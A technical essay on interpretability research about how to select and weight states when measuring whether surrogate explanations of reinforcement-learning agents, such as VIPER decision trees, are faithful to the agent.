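# Which states should count when judging whether an explanation of an agent is faithful

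## Fidelity as an average over states

An explanation of an artificial agent describes what the agent does or why it does it, and is faithful to the degree that it matches the agent. People rely on such explanations when they decide whether to deploy a system, correct it or trust it. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how machine-learning papers define the qualities of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn that an explanation that misses how a model really decides leads its users to wrong inferences and then to wrong decisions. Researchers usually measure the match by comparing the explanation with the agent in many situations and averaging the results into a single number, the explanation's fidelity. This number can change a great deal depending on which situations are included and how much each one counts.

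### An agent, its states and its explanations

CartPole is a small, widely used test problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on it, and earns one point for each time step the pole stays upright, to a maximum of 500. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action. In CartPole, four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. For an agent built on a language model, the state is everything in the model's context at that point. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives its action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode.

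An action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating brings a reward of 1 and, half the time, a move to a permanently bad state; abstaining brings nothing and leaves the agent where it is. With these rewards, abstaining is better by a small amount ε. But ε is the loss from eating cake once and abstaining ever after. An agent that eats at every opportunity loses ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later reward. With γ close to 1, that is almost 2ε. So a difference in action values measures the loss from a single lapse, which understates the loss when the lapse becomes a habit.

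A policy's visit distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy runs. A good CartPole agent spends nearly all its time with the pole close to vertical, where either push usually works because the next one can correct it. Because the agent is good, it rarely reaches states in which the pole is about to fall. A different policy controlling the same cart has its own visit distribution, which may include states that the agent never reaches.

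One way to explain such an agent is to fit a simpler policy that imitates it, a surrogate policy. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, did this for CartPole with a method later known as SILVER. They started from neural-network policies and ended with linear formulas. For one agent the rule is to push left when

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018 > 0$$

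and right otherwise, where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ the pole's angle, and the dotted symbols their velocities. Anyone can check it by hand: a pole leaning right makes the sum negative, so the cart goes right to catch it. Over ten test episodes the formulas earned the full 500 points. That result leaves their fidelity open, since two policies can both keep the pole up while pushing in different directions in many of the same states.

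Some explanations are selected examples of behaviour, which are episodes or single states that someone picks to show people what an agent is like. Others are circuits, which are small parts of a network's internal computation that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. Others are stated reasons, the text in which a language-model agent explains its actions. Surrogate policies are easier to score than any of these, because a surrogate gives an action in every state and an evaluator can compare that action with the agent's own.

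### The usual formula

The standard score for a surrogate is the share of sampled states in which it chooses the same action as the agent:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the sample of states, $|S|$ is its size, and the term inside the sum is 1 where the two policies agree and 0 where they differ. Every state in the sample has equal weight.

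Researchers still measure fidelity this way. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to two Atari games and reported this measure averaged over 100 episodes. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, changed how the surrogates learn but kept the formula. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, exact agreement is unrealistic, so *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared difference between surrogate and agent on test data, which is also a plain average.

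Both Atari papers include surrogates whose average agreement with the agent was a poor guide to how well they played. One surrogate for a Ms. Pac-Man agent agreed with the agent in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a decision tree for a Road Runner agent agreed in only 54.7% and outscored the agent it was copying. Qian and colleagues found a sharper case in LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with four engine commands. For one agent, a decision tree matched the agent's action in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression in 73.0%. When they controlled the craft in the agent's place, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and the logistic regression earned 198.4%.

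This can happen in at least two ways. First, the score would be 78.0% whether the disagreements occurred high above the surface, with plenty of time to correct, or in the last moments over the pad. Second, a surrogate in control of the craft soon reaches states that the agent would not have reached, and agreement on the agent's own states gives no information about them.

Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. That is reasonable for someone who wants a readable replacement for the agent, but a poor choice for someone who wants to understand the agent. Return measures how well the surrogate performs the task, and a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is doing something the agent does not do. Fidelity is the right kind of quantity for judging an explanation, but it should not weight all states equally.

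The repair is a small change to the formula. Give each state a weight $w(s)$ and compute

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_{s} w(s)\cdot \text{agreement}(s)}{\sum_{s} w(s)}$$

where agreement can be the same 0 or 1 as before, or any graded measure of closeness. Setting every weight to 1 recovers the plain score. With weights that differ, this is weighted fidelity.

### Three choices behind one score

A reported fidelity of 90% does not show where the states came from, how much weight each one had, or how the evaluator combined the results.

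Where the states come from matters even before they are weighted. ReShap trains its surrogates on every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes. The earlier version by Qian and Zhao instead searched for one state per pair of actions, on the boundary where the policy was about equally likely to choose either. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so the surrogate was trained on only 36 states. The researchers then scored it on whole episodes, which contain a very different population of states.

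An uninformative source can also make the score meaningless. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in ReShap took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its decision tree collapsed to a single leaf, and any surrogate that always outputs that action scores 100%. Qian and colleagues rightly set those results aside as uninformative.

Selected examples have a similar problem, because an agent's behaviour depends on where an episode begins. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes REACT, a method that searches for starting states whose episodes show the range of an agent's behaviour. When the search rewarded only variety within each episode, the demonstrations resembled those from the usual training start, and their fidelity was near 0.

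A plain average over visited states implicitly weights each situation by how often the agent encounters it, so "equal weighting" already favours routine situations. Averaging by episode adds another weighting, because each state in a short episode counts for more than each state in a long one. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the agent in 98% of the states in a 500-step episode and in half of the states in a 20-step episode that ended in a crash. Pooling the states gives 96% agreement, while averaging the two episodes gives 74%, and both are valid calculations.

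Weights can also correct for a source that the evaluator did not choose. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers cases where fresh data from the agent are impractical to collect and only logs from other policies exist. It trains its explanation models, which assign credit to the features of a state, on those logs and reweights each sample by its relevance under the policy being explained. This technique, called importance sampling, gives noisier estimates as the logged policies differ more from the explained one, because the weights vary more. States that the logs barely cover remain poorly estimated, and a state missing from the logs has no sample to reweight. This is the practical reason for keeping source and weight separate, even though in theory drawing a state twice as often has the same effect as counting it twice.

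Most evaluators then combine the scores for individual states by taking a mean. A percentile or a worst case is stricter, and some work on explanations of language models reports such scores. With all-or-nothing agreement, the worst case is of little use because a single disagreement makes it zero. It becomes informative when agreement is graded or when the evaluator scores groups of states and reports the lowest group score. Scoring by group checks what Subhash and colleagues call homogeneity, which is whether a quality such as fidelity is the same across subgroups. Taking the worst case over individual states also makes most of the weighting irrelevant, because a state with a tiny positive weight can set the minimum as easily as a state with a huge one.

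### A formal account of the choices

The most developed treatment of choices like these concerns predictive models rather than agents. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) begin by observing that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model classes a film review as positive, and an explanation picks out some of the review's words. One test deletes those words and checks that the model's score falls. Another keeps only those words and checks that the score stays high. If the review contains two glowing phrases, either of which is enough by itself for a high score, an explanation that names only one of them fails the first test and passes the second.

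Shanklin and colleagues write such tests in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega; s)]$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons the evaluator makes with the explained input $x$, such as which words to delete. The assessment rule $\ell$ measures how strongly the model's response, read from its score $s$, supports the explanation $e$. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Eight published criteria fit this form. Most use the mean, and one uses a correlation.

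The form carries over to agents fairly directly, though the paper does not apply it to them. A comparison becomes a state, the assessment becomes agreement, and $\nu$ represents both where the states come from and how they are weighted. Means, percentiles and worst cases all satisfy the paper's main requirement on aggregation, that a better result in one comparison must never lower the total.

One of the paper's conditions bars an evaluator from using the model's own score to select or reweight the comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues impose it to keep the three components distinct, and do not present it as a judgment about which evaluations are good. Applied to agents, it would exclude any weight computed from the agent's own action values but allow a weight fixed beforehand on other grounds. There is also an independent reason to take this distinction seriously. If an agent has failed to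 learn that a situation is dangerous, its action values there will look unremarkable, and weights computed from them will make the situation count for little in the score that was supposed to reveal the problem.

The paper argues that it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure of faithfulness. Requiring an explanation to be accurate about the model does not determine what the explanation asserts or which cases the assertion covers. The explanation's use has to determine both, and it can justify one specification over another on three kinds of grounds: explanatory (what form the explanation has and what it is meant to explain), institutional (what the rules require it to disclose) and normative (what purposes the disclosure serves).

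The worked example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding those reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference in score among factors such as credit history. All three grounds support choosing a reference near the approval threshold. First, the notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved. Second, the official interpretation of the regulation gives, as one example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Third, the applicant is supposed to learn where the application fell short. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but its published example uses a considerably stronger profile.

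It is harder to decide how to divide the difference among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. The split avoids counting one effect twice, but it misdirects an applicant who wants to know what to fix. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve this conflict, and their framework has no rule for ranking the grounds when they disagree. The framework is of more modest use to an evaluator of agents, in that it requires whoever picks the states and weights to justify the choice.

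### Weights computed from action values

In reinforcement learning, the most readily available choices for $w(s)$ use the agent's own action values or action probabilities. A delivery robot, for example, might have action values of 10 for passing a pillar on the left, 9.9 for passing it on the right, and −100 for rolling down a flight of stairs.

| Quantity | Definition | Value in this state |
|---|---|---|
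| Action gap | best value minus second-best value | 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 |
| Q-value spread | best value minus worst value | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Best-minus-mean | best value minus the average over all actions | 10 − (−26.7) = 36.7 |
| Policy entropy | −Σ π(a) ln π(a), the uncertainty in the agent's choice | depends on the policy |

The state with the robot at the stairs is trivial by the action gap but vital by the spread. A state with action values 10, 5 and 5 has a gap and a spread of 5, so it counts fifty times as much as the stairs state when states are weighted by gap, but only one twenty-second as much when they are weighted by spread. This difference can't appear in CartPole, which has only two actions. With two actions, the gap equals the spread and best-minus-mean is half of it, so the measures give states different relative weights only when an agent has three or more actions.

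These weights differ in what they assume about how the explanation goes wrong. The regret in a state is the value lost by taking the action the explanation predicts instead of the best one. If the explanation predicts any action but the best, the regret is at least the action gap and at most the spread. Best-minus-mean is the average regret of picking an action at random, so it shrinks as harmless options are added. With ten actions worth 10 and one worth −100, it falls to 10, while the spread stays at 110. If a surrogate sends the robot right instead of left, the regret is only 0.1, but a spread weight penalizes the error as heavily as choosing the stairs. A gap weight penalizes both errors lightly, even though choosing the stairs loses 110.

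Weighting by the gap is still useful. Bellemare and colleagues point out that where the gap is small, a small error in the estimated values can reverse the order of the actions, so the robot's preference for left over right may be an accident of training. Plain fidelity counts a surrogate's failure to match that preference as a full error, while weighting by the gap reduces the penalty. The Q-value spread suits someone who worries more about the stairs, and researchers have used it to train decision-tree surrogates.

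Policy entropy can be calculated from the agent's action probabilities alone, without action values. It is zero when the agent always picks the same action and greatest when all actions are equally likely, so an evaluator who treats confidence as a sign of importance gives more weight to states with low entropy. If the robot picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, it goes left about 52% of the time, right about 48%, and practically never takes the stairs. The entropy is 0.69, against a maximum of 1.10 for three actions. It reflects the robot's indecision between left and right, even though the robot is almost certain to avoid the stairs. For an agent that never randomises, entropy is zero in every state and so cannot distinguish between them.

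All the value-based weights are also measured in the units of the reward. In both Atari papers by Qian and co-workers, the training software replaced every reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1), a common way to keep learning stable. An agent trained this way cannot learn that one prize is worth more than another, so a weight computed from its action values will treat losing either as equally bad.

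## Decision trees copied from game-playing agents

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method that weights states by Q-value spread. VIPER copies a neural-network agent into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state (is the ball to the left of the paddle?) that ends in an action. Bastani and colleagues chose trees because a solver can prove facts about a small tree that it cannot prove about a network. They used the weights to train the tree, and judged it by its return, its size and what a solver could prove about it. They did not report how often the tree and the network choose the same action, so their results are only indirect evidence about fidelity.

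### How VIPER extracts a tree

The method repeats five steps, 80 times over in the Atari experiment:

1. Run the current tree for a few episodes and record every state it reaches. The first round has no tree yet, so run the agent instead.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the agent would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from this pool, picking each state with probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
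5. Fit a new tree to that training set with an ordinary tree-learning algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in validation.

The first three steps come from DAgger, an older algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. A tree that learns only from the agent's episodes gets no training on the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. Running the tree adds those situations to the data.

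VIPER adds step 4. $V(s)$ is the value of the agent's own action, so if the agent always takes the action with the highest value, $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$ is the Q-value spread. States like the delivery robot's at the stairs therefore appear often in the training set. The aim is to use a limited number of branches for critical states, where the choice of action greatly changes the outcome.

VIPER uses $\log \pi(a|s)$ in place of $Q(s,a)$ for the many agents that have action probabilities but no action values. This recovers the spread exactly if the agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, because the logarithms then differ by the same amounts as the action values. For other agents, the weight measures how unlikely training has made the least likely action, which may have little to do with how much reward the agent would lose by taking it.

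### Lost return is summed regret

The theory behind VIPER starts from an identity, Lemma 2.1 in the paper, that relates single decisions to whole episodes. Let an episode last $T$ steps, let $V_t$ and $Q_t$ be the agent's values at step $t$, and let the surrogate $\pi$ control the system from the starting state $s_0$. The regret of the surrogate's action at step $t$ is

$$\ell_t(s_t) = V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

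By definition, the action value is the reward now plus the value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t)) = R(s_t) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})]$$

Substituting this into the regret and adding up over the episode gives a sum in which each $V_{t+1}$ appears twice, once with a minus sign at step $t$ and once with a plus sign at step $t+1$. These cancel. Only the first value, $V_0(s_0)$, and the rewards remain, since nothing is left to earn after the last step. The expected sum of the rewards is the surrogate's own return, so

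$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}[\ell_t(s_t)] = \text{agent's return} - \text{surrogate's return}$$

The return a surrogate loses equals its regret summed over the states that the surrogate itself visits. The cake-eating agent from the previous section is a discounted case, since its total loss is the regret ε summed over every time it comes back to the same state.

The identity also holds when the agent is imperfect. Regret is measured against the agent's own action, so it is negative wherever the surrogate picks a better one. This is how a surrogate can outscore the agent it copies, as the logistic regression did in LunarLander.

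Regret depends on which wrong action the tree chooses, which is unknown until the tree is trained. But a standard tree learner needs a fixed weight for each state before training starts. VIPER therefore uses an upper bound on regret, the difference in value between the best and worst actions in that state. It applies this full difference whenever the tree and agent disagree, and zero when they agree.

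Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on lost return for this substitute. For DAgger, the bound is roughly the error rate times $T$ times $u$, where $u$ is the most return that one wrong action can lose. In CartPole, dropping the pole loses all later reward, so $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$. The bound for the weighted version grows only with $T$, provided the surrogate is accurate in critical states. But the proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so VIPER applies the same weights to trees as a heuristic, without the guarantee.

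### A chain on which agreement misleads

Theorem 2.3 in the paper compares regret with plain agreement on a small artificial problem. With the paper's constants set to $k = 9$, $T = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the problem is a row of positions numbered from −9 to 9. The agent starts each episode at 0 and can try to move left, right or down for at most 30 steps. Moving down works only at position −8, where it leads to a reward of 30. Reaching position 9 earns 29.5. Position −9 is a dead end, and attempting an unavailable move ends the episode.

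The optimal policy goes left eight times and then down, for a return of 30. One surrogate for it always goes left and another always goes right, and each visits ten states before its episode ends. The left-going surrogate chooses the same action as the optimal policy in nine of its ten states, but at −8 it continues left past the prize into the dead end and earns nothing. The right-going surrogate agrees with the optimal policy only at position 9, where right is the only move available, yet it earns 29.5.

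Regret explains the reversal. At positions 0 to 7, a step right has zero regret because the agent still has time to turn round and collect the 30. The step from 8 to 9 has a regret of 0.5 because the agent then gets 29.5 instead of 30. The left-going policy has zero regret everywhere except at −8, where it loses all 30.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement with the optimal policy | 9 of 10 states (90%) | 1 of 10 states (10%) |
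| Agreement weighted by Q-value spread | 89% | 0% |
| Summed regret | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The paper uses a different denominator. It defines the disagreement rate as an average over all $T = 30$ steps, although both episodes end after ten. By that definition, the left-going policy's rate is 1/30, which matches the proof. The right-going policy's rate is 9/30, because no disagreement is possible after the episode ends, but the proof gives it as $1 - 1/T$, or 29/30. The theorem still holds despite this error, because it requires only that the right-going policy's rate not shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, and $k/T$ approaches one third. The average regrets, 1 for the left-going policy and about 0.017 for the right-going one, are correct.

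The table's second row is a bigger problem for VIPER. At every position from −7 to 8, trying to move down ends the episode with no reward, so the worst action is worth 0 while the best is worth 30. At −8 the worst action is the step into the dead end, also worth 0. The spread is 30 in all of these states and zero at the two ends, where no action changes the reward. Weighting by spread gives equal weight to the nine inner states on each path and no weight to the tenth, which was the right-going policy's only agreement. VIPER's training loss is 30 for the left-going policy and 270 for the right-going one, while their true losses are 30 and 0.5.

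Theorem 2.3 shows that regret ranks these policies correctly, but the quantity VIPER trains on does not. The problem is general. If every state has a disastrous action available, such as swerving for a car on a motorway, the spread is large everywhere and weighting states by it changes little.

### Pong, and a start from which the tree loses

The strongest evidence for the weighting comes from Atari Pong, in which a player's score runs from −21 to 21. The agent was a network that averaged a perfect 21 over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues built trees of various depths with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, giving both methods the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle instead of raw pixels. The smallest tree to reach a perfect score had 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. For a score of 20 the sizes were 127 and 3,459, and for a draw, 31 and 127. Bastani and colleagues suggest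 that VIPER's trees are smaller because it prioritizes critical states. The comparison covers only one game, and it measures how small a tree can be and still play well, not how closely it follows the network.

A second experiment used a simplified Pong whose rules can be written as equations. A ball bounces off three walls, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep the ball in play for up to 250 time steps. The network averaged the full 250 steps over 50 runs. VIPER reduced it to a tree of just 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

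Because both the ball's motion and the tree are piecewise linear, Bastani and colleagues could state the tree's correctness as a logical formula: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it must be back there within a fixed number of steps. They gave the negation of this formula to Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. Z3 found such values: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it.

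The original network did not lose from that start, although the researchers note that they could not tell whether it would lose from others. The tree therefore misrepresented the network at a point where the mistake decided the game. Its perfect score did not reveal this error, because sampled runs can easily leave out a rare start.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs: adding a test at the top of the tree that makes it choose a safer action in the region where it had been choosing badly, or lengthening the paddle slightly. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, given a minimum vertical speed for the ball. Both repairs improve the tree's play, but the longer paddle changes the game, not the tree, and the extra test was chosen for safety, without checking that the network would act the same way. The proof doesn't establish anything about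 the network.

### Disagreement over whether the weighting helps

Later comparisons have mostly failed to reproduce the tenfold saving. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted trees with and without the weights on several standard control tasks and on the original Atari version of Pong. On Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average. On the control tasks, the researchers also tracked the weighted loss, which VIPER's weighting is meant to reduce, and trees trained without weights reduced it just as well. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring weighted fidelity. It suggests that, on those tasks, trees that learned to agree with the agent in ordinary states also agreed with it in high-spread states.

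They offer three possible reasons for the conflict with the 2018 result. The agent's action values may have been poorly estimated. Their trees could test the difference between two features, such as the ball's position minus the paddle's, while VIPER's tests used one feature at a time. They also limited the number of leaves, while Bastani and colleagues limited depth. The weight differs too, since they write it as the average action value minus the minimum. If this is a plain average over actions, the robot at the stairs counts 44 times as much as the state with values 10, 5 and 5, compared with 22 times as much when the weight is the spread.

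Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, ran a similar comparison while testing SYMPOL, their method for training a tree directly by reinforcement learning. For three control tasks, they report these average returns over 25 trials:

| Task | Depth 5, unweighted | Depth 5, VIPER | Depth 8, unweighted | Depth 8, VIPER | Neural network |
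|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 | 241 |

VIPER does noticeably better than the unweighted tree on Acrobot at depth 5 and somewhat worse on LunarLander at depth 8, and the other differences are small. On five grid-world tasks, the two methods differed by at most 0.003 on a scale with a maximum near 1, except in one task at depth 5, where VIPER scored 0.651 and the unweighted tree 0.583. On LunarLander, trees this small score far below the network with either method, which shows a limit that no weighting can remove. SYMPOL's own tree reached −57 there, but a tree that learns the task for itself explains only its own behaviour, so it doesn't help someone understand a network they already have.

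Marton and colleagues trained their networks with PPO, a widely used algorithm that produces action probabilities but not action values. VIPER's weights in their comparison therefore presumably came from log-probabilities, and Kohler and colleagues say theirs did whenever the agent was a PPO network. So those null results partly reflect weighting by the agent's confidence, and they don't settle whether accurate action values would help.

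A larger study the following year gives a more mixed picture. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, mainly to test whether a program's running time and file size can stand in for human judgments of its readability. They also compared three ways of copying an agent: plain imitation on the agent's own states, DAgger, and DAgger with VIPER's weights. They scored each surrogate by its return over 100 episodes, on a scale from a random policy to the original agent.

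The weighted version performed best on four Atari games. The agents there had real action values and between 4 and 18 actions to choose from, so the spread should be most informative in these games. However, the comparison used only five repetitions of each method, and even the best Atari surrogates performed much worse than the agents on average. On the simple control tasks, surrogates nearly always matched the agent, which left little for any weighting to improve. The third group of tasks, simulated robots with continuous actions, had no weighted runs.

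The difference between DAgger and plain imitation was clearer, with DAgger doing better on both the simple control tasks and the simulated robots. The two methods differ only in where the states come from. This suggests that, for training a surrogate that performs well, getting the right states into the sample matters more than adjusting their weights afterwards.

Recent papers still differ on whether to weight states. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extends VIPER to teams of agents and computes the weights from the team's joint action values. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) has the same goal as Bastani and colleagues, but it trains its trees on unweighted disagreements and measures fidelity as the plain share of matching actions. Its trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15.

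*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trains its trees only on states in which at least one power line carries more than 0.85 of its rated load, slightly below the level of about 0.9 at which the agent starts to intervene. The threshold comes from the physics of the grid, so a state can qualify even if the agent has failed to learn that it is dangerous. However, the agent still determines which states occur.

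### Weighing the action as well as the state

As the chain problem shows, a weight on states doesn't account for which wrong action the surrogate takes. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) makes this criticism of VIPER, whose tree learner only separates right actions from wrong ones. The paper instead proposes scoring every action by its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The advantage of the action a surrogate picks is the negative of its regret, so sending the delivery robot past the wrong side of the pillar no longer counts as heavily as sending it down the stairs.

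*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) applies the same idea to linear surrogates. Its method, EXPLAIN, adjusts the surrogate to increase its expected advantage and to reduce the squared difference between its action probabilities and the agent's. The first term gives more weight to mistakes that lose more reward, while the second weights imitation equally across states. A constant η sets the balance between them.

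The second term has a theoretical reason behind it. EXPLAIN learns from a fixed set of the agent's own episodes, which is convenient when nobody can keep querying the agent. But the identity for lost return requires the surrogate's visits, and the agent's episodes are a good substitute only if the two policies behave alike. Dispoto and colleagues adapt an existing bound in which the surrogate's return falls short of the agent's by at most its expected disadvantage plus a penalty for the distance between the policies. The penalty has the multiplier

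$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

With γ = 0.99 this is 495,000, while the largest possible discounted return in their setting is 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the two policies are almost identical in every state. The experiments use a constant η of 0.01 or 0.001, chosen separately from the bound.

The clearest success came on a modified pole-balancing task. The agent chose among 100 numbered actions, and the force applied was a sine function of the action number, so several numbers produced practically the same push. Training a surrogate only to imitate the agent penalizes it for choosing a different number even when the push is the same, and plain fidelity also counts that choice as an error. Adding the advantage term gave a higher average return and less variation over six training runs. On Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley,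 small errors matter little and imitation alone was enough.

### Whose visits matter for an explanation

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) tested VIPER on 13 problems small enough to solve exactly. They gave VIPER the optimal policy and its true action values, so poor estimates cannot account for the results. They limited its trees to eight leaves and compared them with trees of the same size that a solver had optimised directly for return. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1.

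VIPER did as well as possible on three of the problems, and on tic-tac-toe it beat the solver's best result after two hours, 0.80 to 0.43. It did badly on a 12-by-12 version of FrozenLake, in which the player crosses slippery ice full of holes, scoring 0.19 to the directly optimised tree's 0.68. Vos and Verwer traced the failure to leaves that controlled the right-hand side of the lake. The optimal policy often goes there, but VIPER's tree never does, so those leaves contribute nothing to its return. The tree had too few other leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

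They describe this as wasted capacity. The identity supports them if the tree is meant to replace the agent, since regret in a state the surrogate never visits adds nothing to the loss. But the capacity is not wasted if the tree is meant to explain the agent. Someone who wants to know how the optimal policy crosses the lake needs to know what it does on the right-hand side, and nothing in the direct optimisation makes the tree accurate there. Regret is still a sensible measure of how bad each wrong prediction is, but an evaluator of explanations should add it up over states the agent visits, or is likely to visit once deployed. The total will then no longer equal the return the surrogate loses.

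Copying a policy exactly can take a much larger tree than matching its return. In another of the 13 problems, a robot crosses a 5-by-5-by-5 grid, and a program designed to copy policies without error used 68 decision nodes to reproduce the optimal policy. A tree with 7 nodes achieved the same return. The smaller tree is easier to read, but it presumably differs from the policy in states where a different action doesn't lower the return.

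Such differences can be obvious when the tree takes control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree copied from an agent that applies smoothly varying forces. The tree's forces closely matched the agent's on the same recorded states, and the tree completed all 50 test episodes when it took control. But it did so by rapidly switching the direction of the force, unlike the agent. Anyone who took the tree as a description of the agent would wrongly expect the agent to move jerkily and cause more wear on a real machine.

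### Matching a model and matching its task

High fidelity does not guarantee good performance, even when there is no agent or sequence of decisions. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to each of several networks that predict a single number, and measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. The network predicted the true costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, the surrogate with only 0.67, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs with 0.78. The surrogate reproduced most of what the network predicted but lost the part that made the network more accurate than the linear model. A fidelity score averaged over all predictions can't show that the surrogate lost the valuable part, just as an agreement rate can't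 show that the one disagreement was at position −8.

In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the top tenth, because the network's error there had nearly doubled. A faithful explanation would have to reproduce the network's poor predictions for high incomes, so the surrogate's better predictions there make it a worse explanation.

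## Showing people the decisions an agent rates as critical

A surrogate policy can predict an action the agent would not take, but recordings show what the agent actually did, so their plain agreement with it is 100% whichever states are selected. The selection can still mislead. Ten clips of a car cruising along an empty motorway are all accurate, but they reveal almost nothing about how it drives in a town. Because plain agreement can't distinguish a good selection from a bad one, researchers test such explanations indirectly, by checking whether people who see them judge the agent more accurately.

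### Ten states to represent a policy

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people what a robot does in its critical states before they decide whether to use it. A passenger can't tell from a self-driving car's million miles without an accident which situations it still cannot handle. On an empty road, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the left, but in a critical state, such as when the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once.

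Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold or if the best action's value exceeds the mean action value by more than one. Entropy is uninformative for an agent that hardly ever acts randomly, so they trained theirs with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for doing its task. The agent then commits to an action mainly where the choice affects its return. They still found entropy less reliable than the value test, because quirks of the environment can raise a policy's entropy. For example, if a simulator cuts all extreme actions back to the same limit, the policy can vary them without lowering its return.

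Many critical states look alike, so the researchers also removed near-repeats. In a simulated highway, they ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, kept the 10% of states with the highest scores, and grouped these into ten clusters using the activity in the last hidden layer of the policy's network. Viewers saw the most critical state from each cluster and what the policy did there. The variety of the ten states therefore also depends on the agent. If its network fails to distinguish two situations, they will fall into the same cluster, and viewers will see at most one of them.

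### What viewers noticed and what they missed

The first study used the game of Pong to test how people react to particular flaws in a set of critical states. It had 72 participants, and the researchers made the sets by hand instead of taking them from a trained agent. One set was correct, while others lacked a critical state, included a state that was not critical, or showed the wrong action in a critical state. A comparison group saw no states and read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Participants then rated their trust and decided, for six game situations, whether they would take control.

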